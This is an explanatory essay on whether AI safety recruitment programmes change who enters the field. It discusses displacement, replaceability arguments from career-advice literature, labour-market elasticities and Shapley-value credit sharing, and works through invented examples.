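# Counterfactual impact of recruitment into AI safety: would the recruits have come anyway?

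## What it means for recruitment to make a difference

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing severe harm through misuse, accidents or people losing control of it. Some researchers test AI models for dangerous abilities, look for signs of deception, or try to work out what a neural network computes internally. Others study regulation and advise governments. They work on the safety teams of AI companies like Anthropic, in non-profit laboratories like Redwood Research and Apollo Research, in policy institutes like GovAI, and in government bodies like the UK's AI Security Institute.

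*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) describes several kinds of outreach that feed these organisations. Bergal works at Coefficient Giving, the funder known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, on a team that gave away over $150 million in 2025 to bring more people into work on global catastrophic risks, mostly those from AI. Many people start with books, blogs and videos. Marius Hobbhahn, who later founded Apollo Research, got a copy of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* from someone in his first week at university. University groups hold reading groups and retreats. Courses, often online, teach the basic arguments and techniques. Fellowships such as MATS pair newcomers with an experienced researcher for a period of research. Workshops and conferences gather students and professionals for a few days. Career advisers, the best known being the non-profit 80,000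 Hours, discuss people's options with them one to one. One person may go through several of these. Adam Kaufman joined a reading group at Harvard, met the head of Redwood Research at a retreat, did MATS at Redwood and then took a job there.

The case for paying for all this rests on what Bergal calls the multiplier effect. Someone who could spend a little time on safety work might instead use that time to persuade an equally talented friend to do such work for life, and so almost double their own career contribution. Bergal points out that the argument depends on how good the person's own work would have been and how easily they can persuade others. It also depends on what the friend would have done otherwise, since the persuader adds nothing if the friend was about to take a safety job anyway, and adds a year of work if the friend would have taken one a year later.

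### Two questions behind a placement figure

Training programmes commonly report a placement figure, the share of alumni who work in the field some months after they finish. This figure counts what happened, whereas counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the programme. *Why Randomize?*, a short guide from J-PAL, a network of researchers who test social programmes, begins by explaining that nobody can observe the world without the programme, so researchers have to infer it.

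The difference a placement makes depends on whether the person would have entered the field without the programme, and whether the job would otherwise have gone to someone equally good.

A programme can bring someone into AI safety without changing what work gets done. For example, a physics graduate who had never heard of AI safety until a friend brought her to a workshop might now test models at a non-profit. If two hundred people applied for her post and the runner-up would have done it just as well, the non-profit would have run the same tests without her. This is displacement: a recruit takes a job or place that another suitable person would have filled. In another case, a computer science student who has worried about AI since school applies for every safety job he sees, and a non-profit hires him after searching for a year. He displaces nobody, but a fellowship deserves no credit for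 his arrival if he would have applied on the same day without it. Displacement matters only where a programme has changed who applies, or when.

Philosophers and career advisers have debated replaceability, or how often a runner-up would do a job as well, for more than a decade. The answer depends largely on what limits the field. In a talent-constrained field, which lacks suitable people more than money, mentors or posts, the job would stay empty or go to someone clearly weaker without the recruit. Some recruits also create posts. Hobbhahn told Bergal that Apollo Research would definitely not exist without MATS, where he had time to develop a research agenda and found his first colleagues. He took nobody's job at Apollo, although the philanthropists who provided its starting capital might otherwise have funded another group.

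### What a programme can change for a person

The largest change a programme can make is its entry effect, the number of people who work in the field only because of it. Neel Nanda, now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, expected as a student to go into finance and nearly accepted a full-time offer from the trading firm Jane Street. He gives some of the credit for changing course to a call with 80,000 Hours, which persuaded him to gather information about safety careers before he was certain he wanted one. How much credit the call deserves is uncertain, because Nanda had at 14 come across online communities that discuss AI risk, and he already knew some of the people the adviser introduced him to.

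Speed-up is how much sooner a programme brings in someone who would have come anyway. Julian Hazell, who works on AI policy at Coefficient Giving, says he "probably would've eventually found" his way into AI governance work regardless, but that a career grant and a GovAI fellowship made him useful much faster. Catherine Brewer, also at Coefficient Giving, estimates that a circle of friends at Oxford gave her a head start of perhaps six months.

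A programme can also make a difference by steering someone who would have joined the field anyway, and just as soon, into a role where they do more good. Bergal believes that many recent hires at the larger research and policy organisations could found or help lead organisations that recruit and train others, and would have more impact there, though Bergal admits to having no rigorous way to compare the two kinds of work. If an adviser persuaded one of those hires to move, the adviser's placement figure would not change, because the person counts as placed either way.

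Lastly, training may help someone do better work in the same job. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, surveyed alumni of its 2022 alignment course. Based on that survey, it claims that the course helped them find impactful roles sooner and gave them tools to do more in those roles.

All of these accounts are participants' own estimates of what they would have done without the programme. Bergal acknowledges that the testimonials are somewhat cherry-picked. They show that each kind of effect plausibly occurs, but not how often.

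The four effects also come in different units. An entrant adds a whole career, a speed-up adds months, and a better role or better work adds some fraction to every year the person would have worked anyway. Animal Advocacy Careers (AAC), a charity that helps skilled people into the animal movement, has tried since 2021 to put such effects on one scale. It counts the people who change careers after using its services, then adjusts for how likely they were to enter the movement anyway and for the value they contribute. Without the first adjustment, someone who was about to join would count the same as someone who had never considered it. The metric has no separate term for speed-up, so its users must decide whether someone who came a year early counts as an entrant, as nothing, or as something in between.

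To estimate its net effect, a programme also has to subtract the value of what its recruits gave up, at least for the people it really diverted. Had Nanda gone to Jane Street, he could have given away some of his earnings, and other people leave work with a more direct benefit. A commenter on Bergal's post asked why someone with ten years' experience of feeding the homeless should switch to AI safety, and reported meeting dozens of people who seemed to feel pressure to switch whatever their skills. Another commenter replied that two doctors with strong public health backgrounds now do exceptional work on AI risk. That is evidence that such people can be good at the new job, but it doesn't show how much public health lost when they left.

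### Estimating what would have happened

Asking alumni whether they would have entered the field anyway is the easiest method. Comparing their careers before and after a program is no better, since a student who had no safety job before a fellowship might well have found one in the following year without it. Comparing participants with people who did not take part introduces selection bias, because those who took part may already have been more likely to enter the field.

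A selection effect is a difference in outcomes that comes from who takes part in a programme rather than from what the programme does. J-PAL notes that it arises whether participants select themselves or someone else selects them. Both happen in a competitive AI safety fellowship, where interested people apply and mentors choose the most promising. Its alumni would therefore outdo other graduates even if the fellowship had no effect on them.

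A 1986 study by the economist Robert LaLonde, revisited in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024), showed how far selection can mislead. An American programme had given up to a year of training to people with very poor job prospects. Because its evaluators chose participants by lot, they could reliably estimate that the training raised later earnings by around $886 for men and $851 for women. LaLonde then replaced the control group with people from national surveys, as an evaluator without a lottery would have had to do. The men in the two surveys had earned about $14,000 and $19,000 on average in 1975, against about $3,000 for the men in the experiment. Even after the standard statistical corrections of the day, the training often appeared to cut earnings heavily. Later researchers came much closer to the experimental result by keeping only survey members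 who resembled the trainees. But when Imbens and Xu tested such methods on earnings from before the training, which it cannot have affected, the results generally failed to support the assumption that the groups were alike.

In LaLonde's case, selection made a useful programme look harmful, because the programme enrolled people who were doing badly. AI safety programmes pick people who are doing well, so the same error would make them look more effective than they are.

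A randomised trial assigns people by chance to receive a programme or not, then compares the two groups. With enough people, the groups start out alike on average, even in traits nobody has measured, such as determination, so a later gap between them reflects the programme. J-PAL's *Introduction to randomized evaluations* stresses that the sample must be large, because in a small one chance differences between people can swamp the effect. A fellowship that takes thirty people a round would struggle to reach a large enough sample.

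Regression discontinuity doesn't need a lottery. It compares people just above and just below an admission cutoff, who should otherwise be alike. Cattaneo and Titiunik (2024), in *Regression Discontinuity Designs*, trace it to a 1960 study by Thistlethwaite and Campbell of students who received public recognition only if they scored above a set mark. If a programme admits everyone who scores at or above the cutoff, the estimated effect is the average outcome of people admitted at the cutoff minus the average outcome they would have had without admission. Researchers estimate the second average from applicants who were narrowly rejected. According to Cattaneo and Titiunik, the most important threat is that people manipulate their scores to get the result they want. A selection panel that raised a favourite's score above the cutoff would cause a similar problem. The result also holds only near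 the cutoff, so a funder can learn what a fellowship does for the last person admitted, but little about what it does for the strongest applicant, who may have had other ways in.

Both methods address whether the person would have come anyway, but as ordinarily used, neither addresses who else would have had the job. Displacement can also bias the comparison between fellows and rejected applicants. Suppose an admitted fellow and a rejected applicant compete for one post, and the fellow gets it because of the fellowship. The fellows' group gains a placement and the rejected group loses one, so the gap between them grows by two, even though the field has one filled post either way.

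Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, ran a trial of job-placement help for young, educated job seekers in France and randomised twice. They first drew by lot the share of job seekers who would be offered help in each of 235 local labour markets, from none to all, and then drew the individuals. This let them see how people without help fared in places where many of their competitors had it. After eight months, those with help were significantly more likely to have a stable job. But the gains faded, and they came partly at the expense of job seekers without help, especially in weak labour markets and where educated workers competed mainly with one another. The programme seems to have had very little net benefit. The result does not carry over directly to AI safety outreach, which also tries to reach people who are not looking for safety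 jobs, whereas these job seekers were already looking for work. It does show that a programme can have a soundly measured effect on its participants and still add almost nothing to the total.

### A hundred alumni

An invented example shows how much can depend on the two questions. A fellowship has 100 alumni, and 60 of them work in AI safety 18 months after it ends. Suppose we knew what each of the 60 would have done without it.

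| Group | People |
|---|---|
| Alumni in the field after 18 months | 60 |
| Would have entered at the same time anyway | 25 |
| Would have entered anyway, but a year later | 20 |
| Would never have entered | 15 |
| Of those 15, hold jobs that equally good applicants would have filled | 10 |
| Net additions to the field | 5 |

The fellowship can advertise 60 recruits. It has produced 15 new entrants, plus 20 person-years of additional work from the 20 people who came a year early. Two in three of the new entrants displaced someone equally good, which leaves 5 net additions. If the same share of the early arrivals' jobs would otherwise have been held by someone equally good, the 20 person-years would fall to about 7.

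The entry effect is a small difference between two larger numbers, so a small error in either can change it a lot. If 50 of the alumni would have come anyway, rather than 45, the number of new entrants falls by a third, from 15 to 10. The result also depends on when people are counted. Suppose that the 20 early arrivals found their jobs nine months after the fellowship and would have started at 21 months without it. At month 18, a perfectly matched comparison group would have only 25 people in the field, and the fellowship would seem to have brought in 35. Three years later the same comparison would give 15, provided that nobody had left.

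The table also leaves out any improvement in recruits' roles and work, which could be as large as any effect it includes. If the fellowship made the 45 people who were coming anyway 10% more productive, that would be worth 4.5 extra researchers a year, nearly as much as the 5 net additions, but it would not appear in placement figures. The 15 people who came because of the fellowship left or passed up other careers, which counts against it. The 10 applicants they displaced may have gone into work about as valuable as those careers, in which case the loss outside the field is about 5 careers. Or they may have found other safety jobs that would have stayed empty, in which case the field gained more than 5 people.

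## The replaceability argument in career choice

80,000 Hours built some of its earliest advice on the idea that if you turn down a job, a runner-up will usually do it nearly as well. Benjamin Todd, one of its founders, gives the standard example in the 80,000 Hours article *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). If a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations had turned down her job, the hospital would probably have hired someone else, who would have saved many of the same patients. The difference she makes is therefore smaller than 100 lives.

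Jeff Kaufman's *Replaceability* (2012) applies the idea to a whole career. A surgeon who performs two life-saving operations a week, 45 weeks a year, from age 25 to 70 will perform about 4,000. If she retires at 47, her colleagues work a little more while the hospital looks for a replacement, and other surgeons save the 2,000 or so people she would have saved.

The reasoning combines four claims:

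- The impact of taking a job is the difference between what happens if you take it and what happens if you don't.
- If you don't take it, someone else will.
- That person will do it almost as well as you would.
- It makes no difference what that person would have done if you had taken it.

If all four claims hold, and the replacement would have saved 95 of the 100 patients, the surgeon's impact is five lives. Even the argument's critics accept that impact is the difference between what happens and what would have happened otherwise. The other three claims depend on the particular labour market, so they can be true of surgeons in one country and false of researchers in a new field.

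### Earning to give

William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to found 80,000 Hours, used the argument to rank careers. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), he imagines a graduate called Sophie, who can work as a charity doctor in a poor country for $50,000 a year, or earn $150,000 in a lucrative job and donate two-thirds of it. If she would save ten lives a week at the charity and her replacement would save nine, her work there saves one extra life a week. Her donations are harder to replace, because the person who would take the lucrative job if she refused it would probably give away very little.

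MacAskill adds that Sophie could pay for more than one charity worker, choose the most cost-effective charities, and redirect her money if she changed her mind about what mattered most. He guesses that a typical graduate could fund two workers at charities ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined. He also guesses that half the benefit of her own charity work would have happened anyway. Multiplying two by ten by two, he concludes that donating does 40 times as much good.

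MacAskill's assumption that the replacement would do half as much good is a guess, and it doesn't match his own example, in which the replacement saves nine-tenths as many lives as Sophie. At nine-tenths, donating would come out 200 times better instead of 40. If the charity could find nobody else, the figure would be 20, so the assumption about replacement can change the answer tenfold. MacAskill acknowledges in a footnote that replacement can be considerably more complex than in his example, but holds that this doesn't affect the basic philosophical point. It does matter to anyone who wants to use the figure of 40 to choose a career.

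MacAskill then extended the reasoning to jobs that do harm. If Sophie refuses a job as a petrochemical engineer, another engineer will take it and the company will emit as much carbon dioxide as before. If she takes the job, she might emit less than that engineer would, because she cares about the damage. MacAskill concluded that her taking the job makes nobody worse off, and that her donations make some people better off. He excluded careers he called reprehensible, such as working as a hit man. An early 80,000 Hours post, *The replaceability effect*, made a similar case for banking. It compared an ethically motivated banker who gives away half his income with the person who would otherwise have the job.

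A critic writing for the Oxford Uehiro Centre, a practical ethics research centre, quoted a Wall Street veteran's view that the people who packaged mortgages into securities did more harm than all their earnings could undo. That judgement is about the whole industry. It is relevant to one banker's choice only to the extent that the industry grows when she joins, and MacAskill assumed it would not.

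### Why 80,000 Hours retreated

By 2015 Todd thought people were drawing two wrong conclusions from the argument. Some took harmful jobs in order to donate or build skills, and dismissed the harm because someone else would have done it. Others dismissed the good they could do at an effective non-profit for the same reason. Todd pointed out that the argument shows only that your true impact is less than it appears, not how much less, so the remaining benefit or harm can still be large.

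He gave three reasons to expect the reduction to be modest in many skilled jobs. The employer may be unable to hire anyone else at the same salary. If it can, the person it preferred may be much better than the next candidate. The runner-up can also do something useful elsewhere.

Small changes to the original assumptions can greatly change the result. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the surgeon's post would have stayed empty, and that a replacement would have saved 80 of her 100 patients. Without her, the hospital would save 56 people on average, so she makes a difference of 44 lives rather than the five in the simple argument. This estimate leaves out whatever the runner-up does when she takes the job.

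On harmful jobs, Todd added that most non-consequentialist moral theories, which don't judge acts by their results alone, forbid harming people even if someone else would otherwise have done it. If a hitman is about to shoot someone, it is still wrong to shoot the victim first. Harmful work may also damage a person's character and reputation, or encourage others to do the same.

Todd apologised for having sometimes implied that a person's direct impact is typically near zero, and for being slow to correct this. He feared that it had discouraged people from joining high-impact organisations, including 80,000 Hours. He still made the narrower claim that a person's true impact differs from their apparent impact. He also still accepted the argument for earning to give, but thought it relatively weak compared with others, such as some people's unusual talent for making money. He recommended asking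 the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you, or using more reliable considerations like how well you suit the job, instead of applying a general discount for replaceability.

His evidence that good people are hard to replace was mostly that organisations often say they struggle to hire. An employer who says this may be unable to fill the post, or may have several adequate candidates but be waiting for a better one. The surgeon's replacement argument fails in the first case but largely holds in the second.

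### The displacement chain

The runner-up for a job usually takes another one, and may displace somebody there. Todd's master's thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012), had already distinguished a "Simple Analysis", which compares a worker with their replacement, from a "Sophisticated Analysis", which counts every step of this chain of displacement. The early 80,000 Hours post on banking also mentioned the chain but set it aside, arguing that competition for banking jobs would keep its effects small.

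Counting the later steps can change the answer a lot. Suppose three charity clinics each want a doctor, and Ana decides to apply. The numbers in this invented example are lives saved per week.

| Clinic | Without Ana | With Ana |
|---|---|---|
| City | Ben, 9 | Ana, 10 |
| Town | Chloe, 6 | Ben, 7 |
| Village | Nobody, 0 | Chloe, 4 |
| Total | 15 | 21 |

If we compare Ana only with Ben, her impact is one life a week. If we follow everyone, it is six, and most of the gain comes from the village clinic, where she will never work. If that clinic did not exist and Chloe left medicine for an office job, Ana's impact would be only two lives a week.

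Baseball statisticians calculate a player's "wins above replacement" by comparing him with someone a team could call up at any time, who is only just good enough to play. In career choice, the corresponding comparison is with the weakest person who gets into the field. Suppose a field has 100 equally important posts and 150 qualified people who want one. When a strong newcomer takes a post, the person she displaces takes another, and so on until the person who would have held the last post is left without one. The field gains the newcomer's work and loses that person's, however close in ability the newcomer was to her immediate runner-up.

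On this view replaceability still matters, because in a crowded field a newcomer of average ability may contribute little more than the person who drops out. But a very able newcomer contributes much more than a comparison with her runner-up suggests. That comparison also makes small fields look too attractive, because neighbouring candidates in a small pool tend to be further apart in ability. It is harder to decide who belongs to the pool, since a rejected applicant for a technical research job may be a plausible candidate for one policy job and useless in another.

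### When the displaced person has other priorities

The people along a chain may not care about the same problems. Suppose a recruit to an AI safety organisation does ten units of useful work a year, and the runner-up would have done nine. The runner-up does nine units a year in pandemic prevention instead. Someone who values the two causes equally should credit the recruit with ten units, because the runner-up's nine units still happen in another field. Someone who thinks only AI safety matters should credit the recruit with one unit, and someone who values pandemic work a third as highly as AI safety should credit the recruit with four.

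At each step in the chain, people's priorities probably differ more from the first person's. The person who just missed a safety job is likely to care about AI risk, but whoever he displaces from his next job may not, and the next person may have no altruistic aims at all. Gains late in the chain are therefore worth less to the first person, unless she shares the aims of the people who make them. The clinics in the example all save lives, so this discount doesn't apply there.

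The effect is largest at organisations that serve several causes. An adviser who thinks AI risk is by far the most important problem might win a job at a general careers charity over someone who cares most about farm animals. If the rejected candidate then joins an animal charity, the adviser has indirectly helped animals, which may be good but is not what she wanted. Earning to give also looks better when priorities differ than a full chain analysis with shared priorities would suggest, because the donor chooses where the money goes.

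### Comparing yourself with the marginal hire

Nobody can trace a real displacement chain very far. In 2013, Paul Christiano, who later became a prominent AI alignment researcher, proposed ways around this. One was to consider the chain as part of a large labour market. If each displaced person displaces another, the newcomer's effect spreads over many jobs, and on average the workforce gains one more person with her skills. The result depends less on which job she takes than on what the market rewards people like her for doing. An altruist can still change the outcome by being willing to do work that others would refuse at the same pay, because she very slightly shifts which jobs people in general are willing to do.

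Christiano's draft notes from the same year give a more practical test for choosing between working on a project and funding it. You compare yourself with the next person who would join if the project raised its wages, and see whether you are relatively better at the work or at earning money. Suppose you create value V by working on the project and could earn a salary S elsewhere. With that money you could hire Alice, who earns S′ now and would create V′ on the project. By this test, you should leave and pay for Alice if V′/S′ is greater than V/S.

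Suppose your work is worth 100 units and you could earn $200,000 instead. If Alice's work is worth 80 units and she earns $100,000, your salary could pay for two people like her, who together produce 160 units, so earning to give is better. But if Alice is about as capable as you, she can probably earn about $200,000 too, and your salary would pay only for her 80 units. Christiano used this to question a popular argument for earning to give. Talented young people sometimes expected to make $20 million over a career in finance or technology, enough to employ several researchers for life. He asked why, if people of their ability could really expect that much, the researchers they hoped to hire would accept several times less.

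He tentatively concluded that people in effective altruism, the movement from which 80,000 Hours grew, undervalued direct work. People who care about a project work harder in ways managers can't monitor, so an equal replacement is hard to hire. A worker who is two-thirds as productive may also be worth much less than two-thirds as much, because training and managing him takes just as much time.

The test makes the terms "funding-constrained" and "talent-constrained" more precise. In a funding-constrained organisation, the next hire would be someone well suited to the work whom it can't afford. In a talent-constrained one, the next hire would be a poor substitute or would demand a very high wage. Someone choosing a career can therefore learn more by asking an organisation what its next hire would be like than from a general statement that talent is scarce.

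### How many jobs one more worker adds

80,000 Hours also asked an economist for help. Its *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014), by Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan, addresses the narrower question of how many more jobs of a certain kind come to exist if one more person becomes willing to do them.

In the standard model of a competitive labour market, the newcomer pushes pay down slightly. Employers respond by creating jobs, and some existing workers respond by leaving. The split depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of demand, e_d, is the percentage by which employers increase hiring when pay falls by 1%. The elasticity of supply, e_s, is the percentage by which the number of willing workers falls when pay falls by 1%. The number of jobs that one newcomer adds is then:

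e_d / (e_d + e_s)

Suppose a field has 1,000 workers, e_d is 0.5 and e_s is 1.5. If pay fell by 1%, employers would create 5 jobs and 15 workers would leave, making room for 20 people. To make room for one newcomer, pay has to fall by 0.05%, which creates a quarter of a job and leads three-quarters of a worker to leave. The formula gives the same answer, 0.5 / (0.5 + 1.5) = 0.25. If the two elasticities are equal, the newcomer adds half a job.

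O'Keeffe-O'Donovan argues that the figure of a quarter of a job per extra worker is an average. Most employers won't notice one extra applicant, so most extra workers don't affect hiring, but a few lead an employer to hire more people. If 1,000 extra workers would together change how many people employers hire, each has on average a thousandth of that effect.

The harder problem is that economists have few good estimates for particular occupations. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan cites two studies of how readily nurses respond to the pay at an individual hospital. One found a supply elasticity between 1.3 and 3.8, and the other 0.1. If demand elasticity were 1, putting 3.8 into the formula would give about a fifth of a job and 0.1 about nine-tenths. He therefore reasons from what each market is like, and his conclusions are guesses:

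| Kind of job | Jobs one entrant adds | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Medical school or British barrister training | About 0 | The number of places is more or less fixed |
| Banking and consultancy | Less than 0.5 | Workers move easily to other industries |
| Qualified doctors | About 0.5 | Neither employers nor doctors respond much to pay |
| Charities | Perhaps 0.5 to 1 | Workers strongly want to stay in the sector |
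| Highly specialised posts, such as at the charity evaluator GiveWell | Close to 1 | The employer can't find enough suitable people |

The estimate for charities is hard to reconcile with MacAskill's. MacAskill reasoned that Sophie is easy to replace because many people want charity jobs. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan reasoned that people who want charity jobs stay when pay falls, so charities can afford to hire more of them. The two disagree about what charities do with surplus applicants. If charities lower salaries and expand, Sophie adds most of a job. If they keep salaries the same and reject more people, she adds none, and MacAskill is closer to the truth.

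The table also separates two cases in the surgeon example. A student who takes a fixed place at medical school adds no doctors, while a qualified surgeon who retires at 47, as in Kaufman's story, may leave the country with about half a surgeon fewer. Neither figure translates directly into lives saved, because hospitals treat the most urgent cases first. Gregory Lewis, in 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 2)*, estimated that medicine's total benefit works out at about 70 lives per British doctor's career. But when he plotted health against the number of doctors in each country, the curve was nearly flat for rich countries, so one more doctor there saves far fewer than 70. On EconTalk's *Making Your 80,000 Hours Count* (2026), Todd estimated that a typical British doctor saves about one life per ten years of work, or four over a 40-year career, and suggested that diminishing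 returns might be the most important reason the number is so low. Because the surgeon's small impact depends heavily on how many doctors there already are, it tells us little about a field with far fewer workers.

### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that pay adjusts and that employers hire more when labour gets cheaper. Many non-profit jobs don't work this way. If a funder has money for six fellowships at a set stipend, it will award six whether 10 people apply or 300. An extra applicant may improve the quality of the fellows but won't increase their number. The same happens when each fellow needs a mentor and there are only six mentors.

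At the other extreme, a funder may create a job for one particular person, such as the founder of a new laboratory. She then adds one full job, minus any jobs that the same money would have created elsewhere.

Ben Kuhn pointed out in *Replaceability arguments are overblown* that some employers, such as the trading firm Jane Street, hire everyone who meets their standard. Someone who joins such a firm takes nobody's place, so replaceability doesn't excuse any harm the firm does. It also doesn't reduce the good someone does by joining a charity that hires the same way. Christiano objected in a comment on the post that the standard can move. If more able people enter the sector, each extra hire becomes less valuable and firms eventually raise the bar, so today's hire may keep someone else from getting a job a year later. In another comment, Todd guessed that one more worker in an ordinary job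 market adds between 0.2 and 0.8 jobs.

All these figures count jobs without accounting for who holds them. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan assumed that workers have roughly equal skill. This simplification is reasonable for a large occupation but poor for research, where the best candidate may contribute as much as several adequate ones.

### What changes for a recruiter

Someone choosing a career decides about one job, whereas a recruiter adds a person to the pool that employers hire from. How much difference this makes depends on how many suitable people are already in the pool.

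The value of adding a recruit can fall quickly as the number of other applicants grows. In a simple model, each applicant has an ability score drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 100, and the employer always hires the best applicant. With n applicants, the expected score of the person hired is 100n/(n + 1). A recruit who is the only applicant raises the expected score from 0 to 50. If four others have already applied, the recruit raises it from 80 to 83.3, and if 100 others have applied, by about a hundredth of a point. Recruiting an average person into that last pool achieves almost nothing for the post, even if the recruit gets the job and is counted as a placement.

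Real abilities probably don't spread evenly between two limits. If a few people are far better than everyone else, another applicant is worth more, because that applicant may be one of the few. A programme that is good at finding such people can make a large difference in a crowded field, while one that finds capable but ordinary applicants makes very little difference. Employers also make mistakes, and more applicants give them more applications to misjudge.

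A field can have too many applicants for some jobs and too few for others. Suppose 200 people apply for each junior research post, while posts for people who can lead a team stay open for a year. A programme that trains more juniors then adds little at first. Its later effect depends on whether some of its alumni learn to lead teams, which requires a place to learn. A programme that persuades one experienced manager to change fields might fill an empty post immediately and create new jobs for the juniors she would supervise. Evidence on hiring is needed to tell whether AI safety has been in this situation.

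The question of replaceability also applies to outreach that feeds another programme. A university group that sends ten more applicants to a fellowship that would fill its 30 places anyway adds no fellows, just as an extra applicant to medical school adds no doctors. The extra applicants can improve the choice of fellows, and they can add people to the field if rejected applicants find another way in.

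*Altruistic organizations should consider counterfactuals* applies the argument to employers, suggesting that they ask what each candidate would do if they weren't hired. Someone deeply committed to a cause would probably find another way to help it, which counts against hiring them over an equally able person who would otherwise do nothing useful. For recruiters, this implies spending less effort on people who already intend to work on AI safety and more on capable people who have never considered it. Christiano's observation about motivation is a reason against this, since people who care about the work do more of it unsupervised, and those who need the most persuading may care least.

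The people a recruit displaces may have come through another programme. If two fellowships each train enough people to fill the same 30 posts, closing either one would do the field little harm, though closing both might leave the posts empty.

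## Dividing credit when several programmes influenced one person

Adam Kaufman went through a reading group, a retreat and a MATS fellowship before he took his job at Redwood Research. Suppose he would not have ended up there if any one of the three had been missing. The organisers of each could then truthfully claim a counterfactual impact of one recruit, and their claims would add up to three recruits, although together they recruited only one person.

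The total can also be too low. If a student went through two fellowships and either would have been enough to bring him into the field, closing one would have changed nothing, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero. Yet he would not have come if both had been closed. Nuño Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives the example of calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented at about the same time. If either had never lived, the other would still have invented it, so by this measure neither contributed anything.

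To find one programme's counterfactual impact, we imagine a world in which only that programme is missing. To find the impact of two programmes together, we imagine a world without either. If a recruit needed both programmes, removing either one loses that recruit, and so does removing both. The separate figures correctly describe what would happen if one programme closed and the other carried on, but adding them counts the same recruit twice.

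### Double and triple counting

Organisations that try to influence the same people often add such figures together, or let their donors do it. In *Triple counting impact in EA*, Joey Savoie (2018) warned that if five organisations were each necessary for an outcome and each took full credit, the effective altruism movement would claim 500% of the impact. In his example, someone hears about effective giving from one charity, signs the pledges of two others, and then gives $1,000 through the charity evaluator GiveWell. If each of the four organisations spent $500 to win this donor, each can report raising two dollars for every dollar spent, although together they spent $2,000 to raise $1,000.

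A similar overlap arose between 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities. 80,000 Hours counted 115 people who took the pledge in 2016 because of its advice. It left out anyone who said they would have taken it soon anyway, and valued each pledge at £58,000, Giving What We Can's estimate of the extra donations. Giving What We Can could count the same donations. 80,000 Hours noted that it had also helped persuade some people whom Giving What We Can then won over and counted as its own, and it expected the errors roughly to balance. Even if they balance for 80,000 Hours, a donor who adds both organisations' totals will still count some pledges twice.

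Savoie suggested that organisations publish their methods, measure impact in similar ways, and let independent evaluators check the results. Someone replying for 80,000 Hours thought that cases where each group was fully necessary were uncommon. If one group had not existed, a similar one might have done the same work, and the people it helped might have found something else useful to do. 80,000 Hours rarely claimed more than 30% of the impact of a career change, and usually assumed that it had brought the change forward by six months to four years.

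Such modest claims make double counting less likely but don't rule it out, since four groups that each claimed 30% of the credit for a recruit would together claim 120%.

### A worked case with three programmes

The Shapley value divides credit so that the shares always add up to the total. Each contributor's share is the value it adds when it joins, averaged over every order in which the contributors could join one at a time.

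Suppose a student enters AI safety only if a university group reaches her and she also has either a career advising call or a fellowship. She has all three. Without the group she would not have entered, so its counterfactual credit is 1. If she had missed only the call or only the fellowship, she would still have entered, so each of those has a counterfactual credit of 0.

There are six possible orders:

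| Order of joining | Who completes the set she needs |
|---|---|
| Group, call, fellowship | Call |
| Group, fellowship, call | Fellowship |
| Call, group, fellowship | Group |
| Call, fellowship, group | Group |
| Fellowship, group, call | Group |
| Fellowship, call, group | Group |

The group completes the set in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 4/6, or 2/3. The call and the fellowship each complete it in one order, so each gets 1/6. The shares add up to one recruit.

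With more contributors, it is easier to go through the combinations than the orders. If v(S) is the value that a set of contributors S produces, and there are n contributors in all, contributor i receives the sum, over every set S that doesn't include i, of:

|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here |S| is the number of contributors in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i, and the bracket is what i adds to them. The call adds something only when the group has already joined and the fellowship has not. For that set the fraction is 1! × 1! / 3! = 1/6, as before.

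The orders are imaginary. In real life the student probably joined the group first and did the fellowship last, and a rule that credited only the last programme before her first job would give the fellowship all the credit. Sempere counts it as an advantage that the Shapley value doesn't give anyone extra credit for arriving late. He lists three other properties: the shares add up to the total, contributors who add the same amount get the same share, and someone who adds nothing to any combination gets nothing. Together these four properties determine the formula, so any other way of dividing credit lacks at least one.

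### The case for sharing credit

Sempere's main argument is that people who each try to maximise their own counterfactual impact can together do less good. In his example, Alice and Bob each have $1,000 to give. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project that produces 15 units of good, or each fund a separate $1,000 project that produces 10. The joint project needs both of them, so each can claim a counterfactual impact of 15 units, compared with 10 for a separate project. But the joint project produces only 15 units in total, while the separate projects produce 20. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each for the joint project and 10 each for the separate ones, so maximising Shapley value would lead them to the better option.

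Alice and Bob can still reach the better option through counterfactual reasoning. If Alice expects Bob to fund one of the separate projects, she does the most good by funding the other separate project. They choose the worse option if each expects the other to fund the joint project. They could avoid this by talking to each other and deciding as if they were one donor with $2,000.

The Shapley value also gives some credit to people who are replaceable. Suppose an organisation has one post worth 100 units, and two equally good applicants who would otherwise do nothing useful. Each applicant's counterfactual impact is zero, because the other would have taken the job. Sempere calculates Shapley values of about 67 for the organisation and 17 for each applicant, the same split as between the university group and the two other programmes above. With three applicants, the organisation's share rises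 to 75 and each applicant's falls to about 8. (Sempere's figures for seven applicants are actually those for six.) In general, the organisation gets n/(n + 1) of the value with n such applicants, so most of the credit goes to whoever created the post when there are many applicants.

### Why the shares are hard to calculate

The shares depend on who counts as a contributor. The student in the worked case also had to choose the field. If she counts as a fourth contributor, she and the university group each get 5/12, and the call and the fellowship each get 1/12. The group's share falls from 2/3 even though it did nothing differently. If instead one organisation ran both the call and the fellowship and counted as a single contributor, it would get 1/2, compared with the 1/3 that the two programmes got between them when counted separately.

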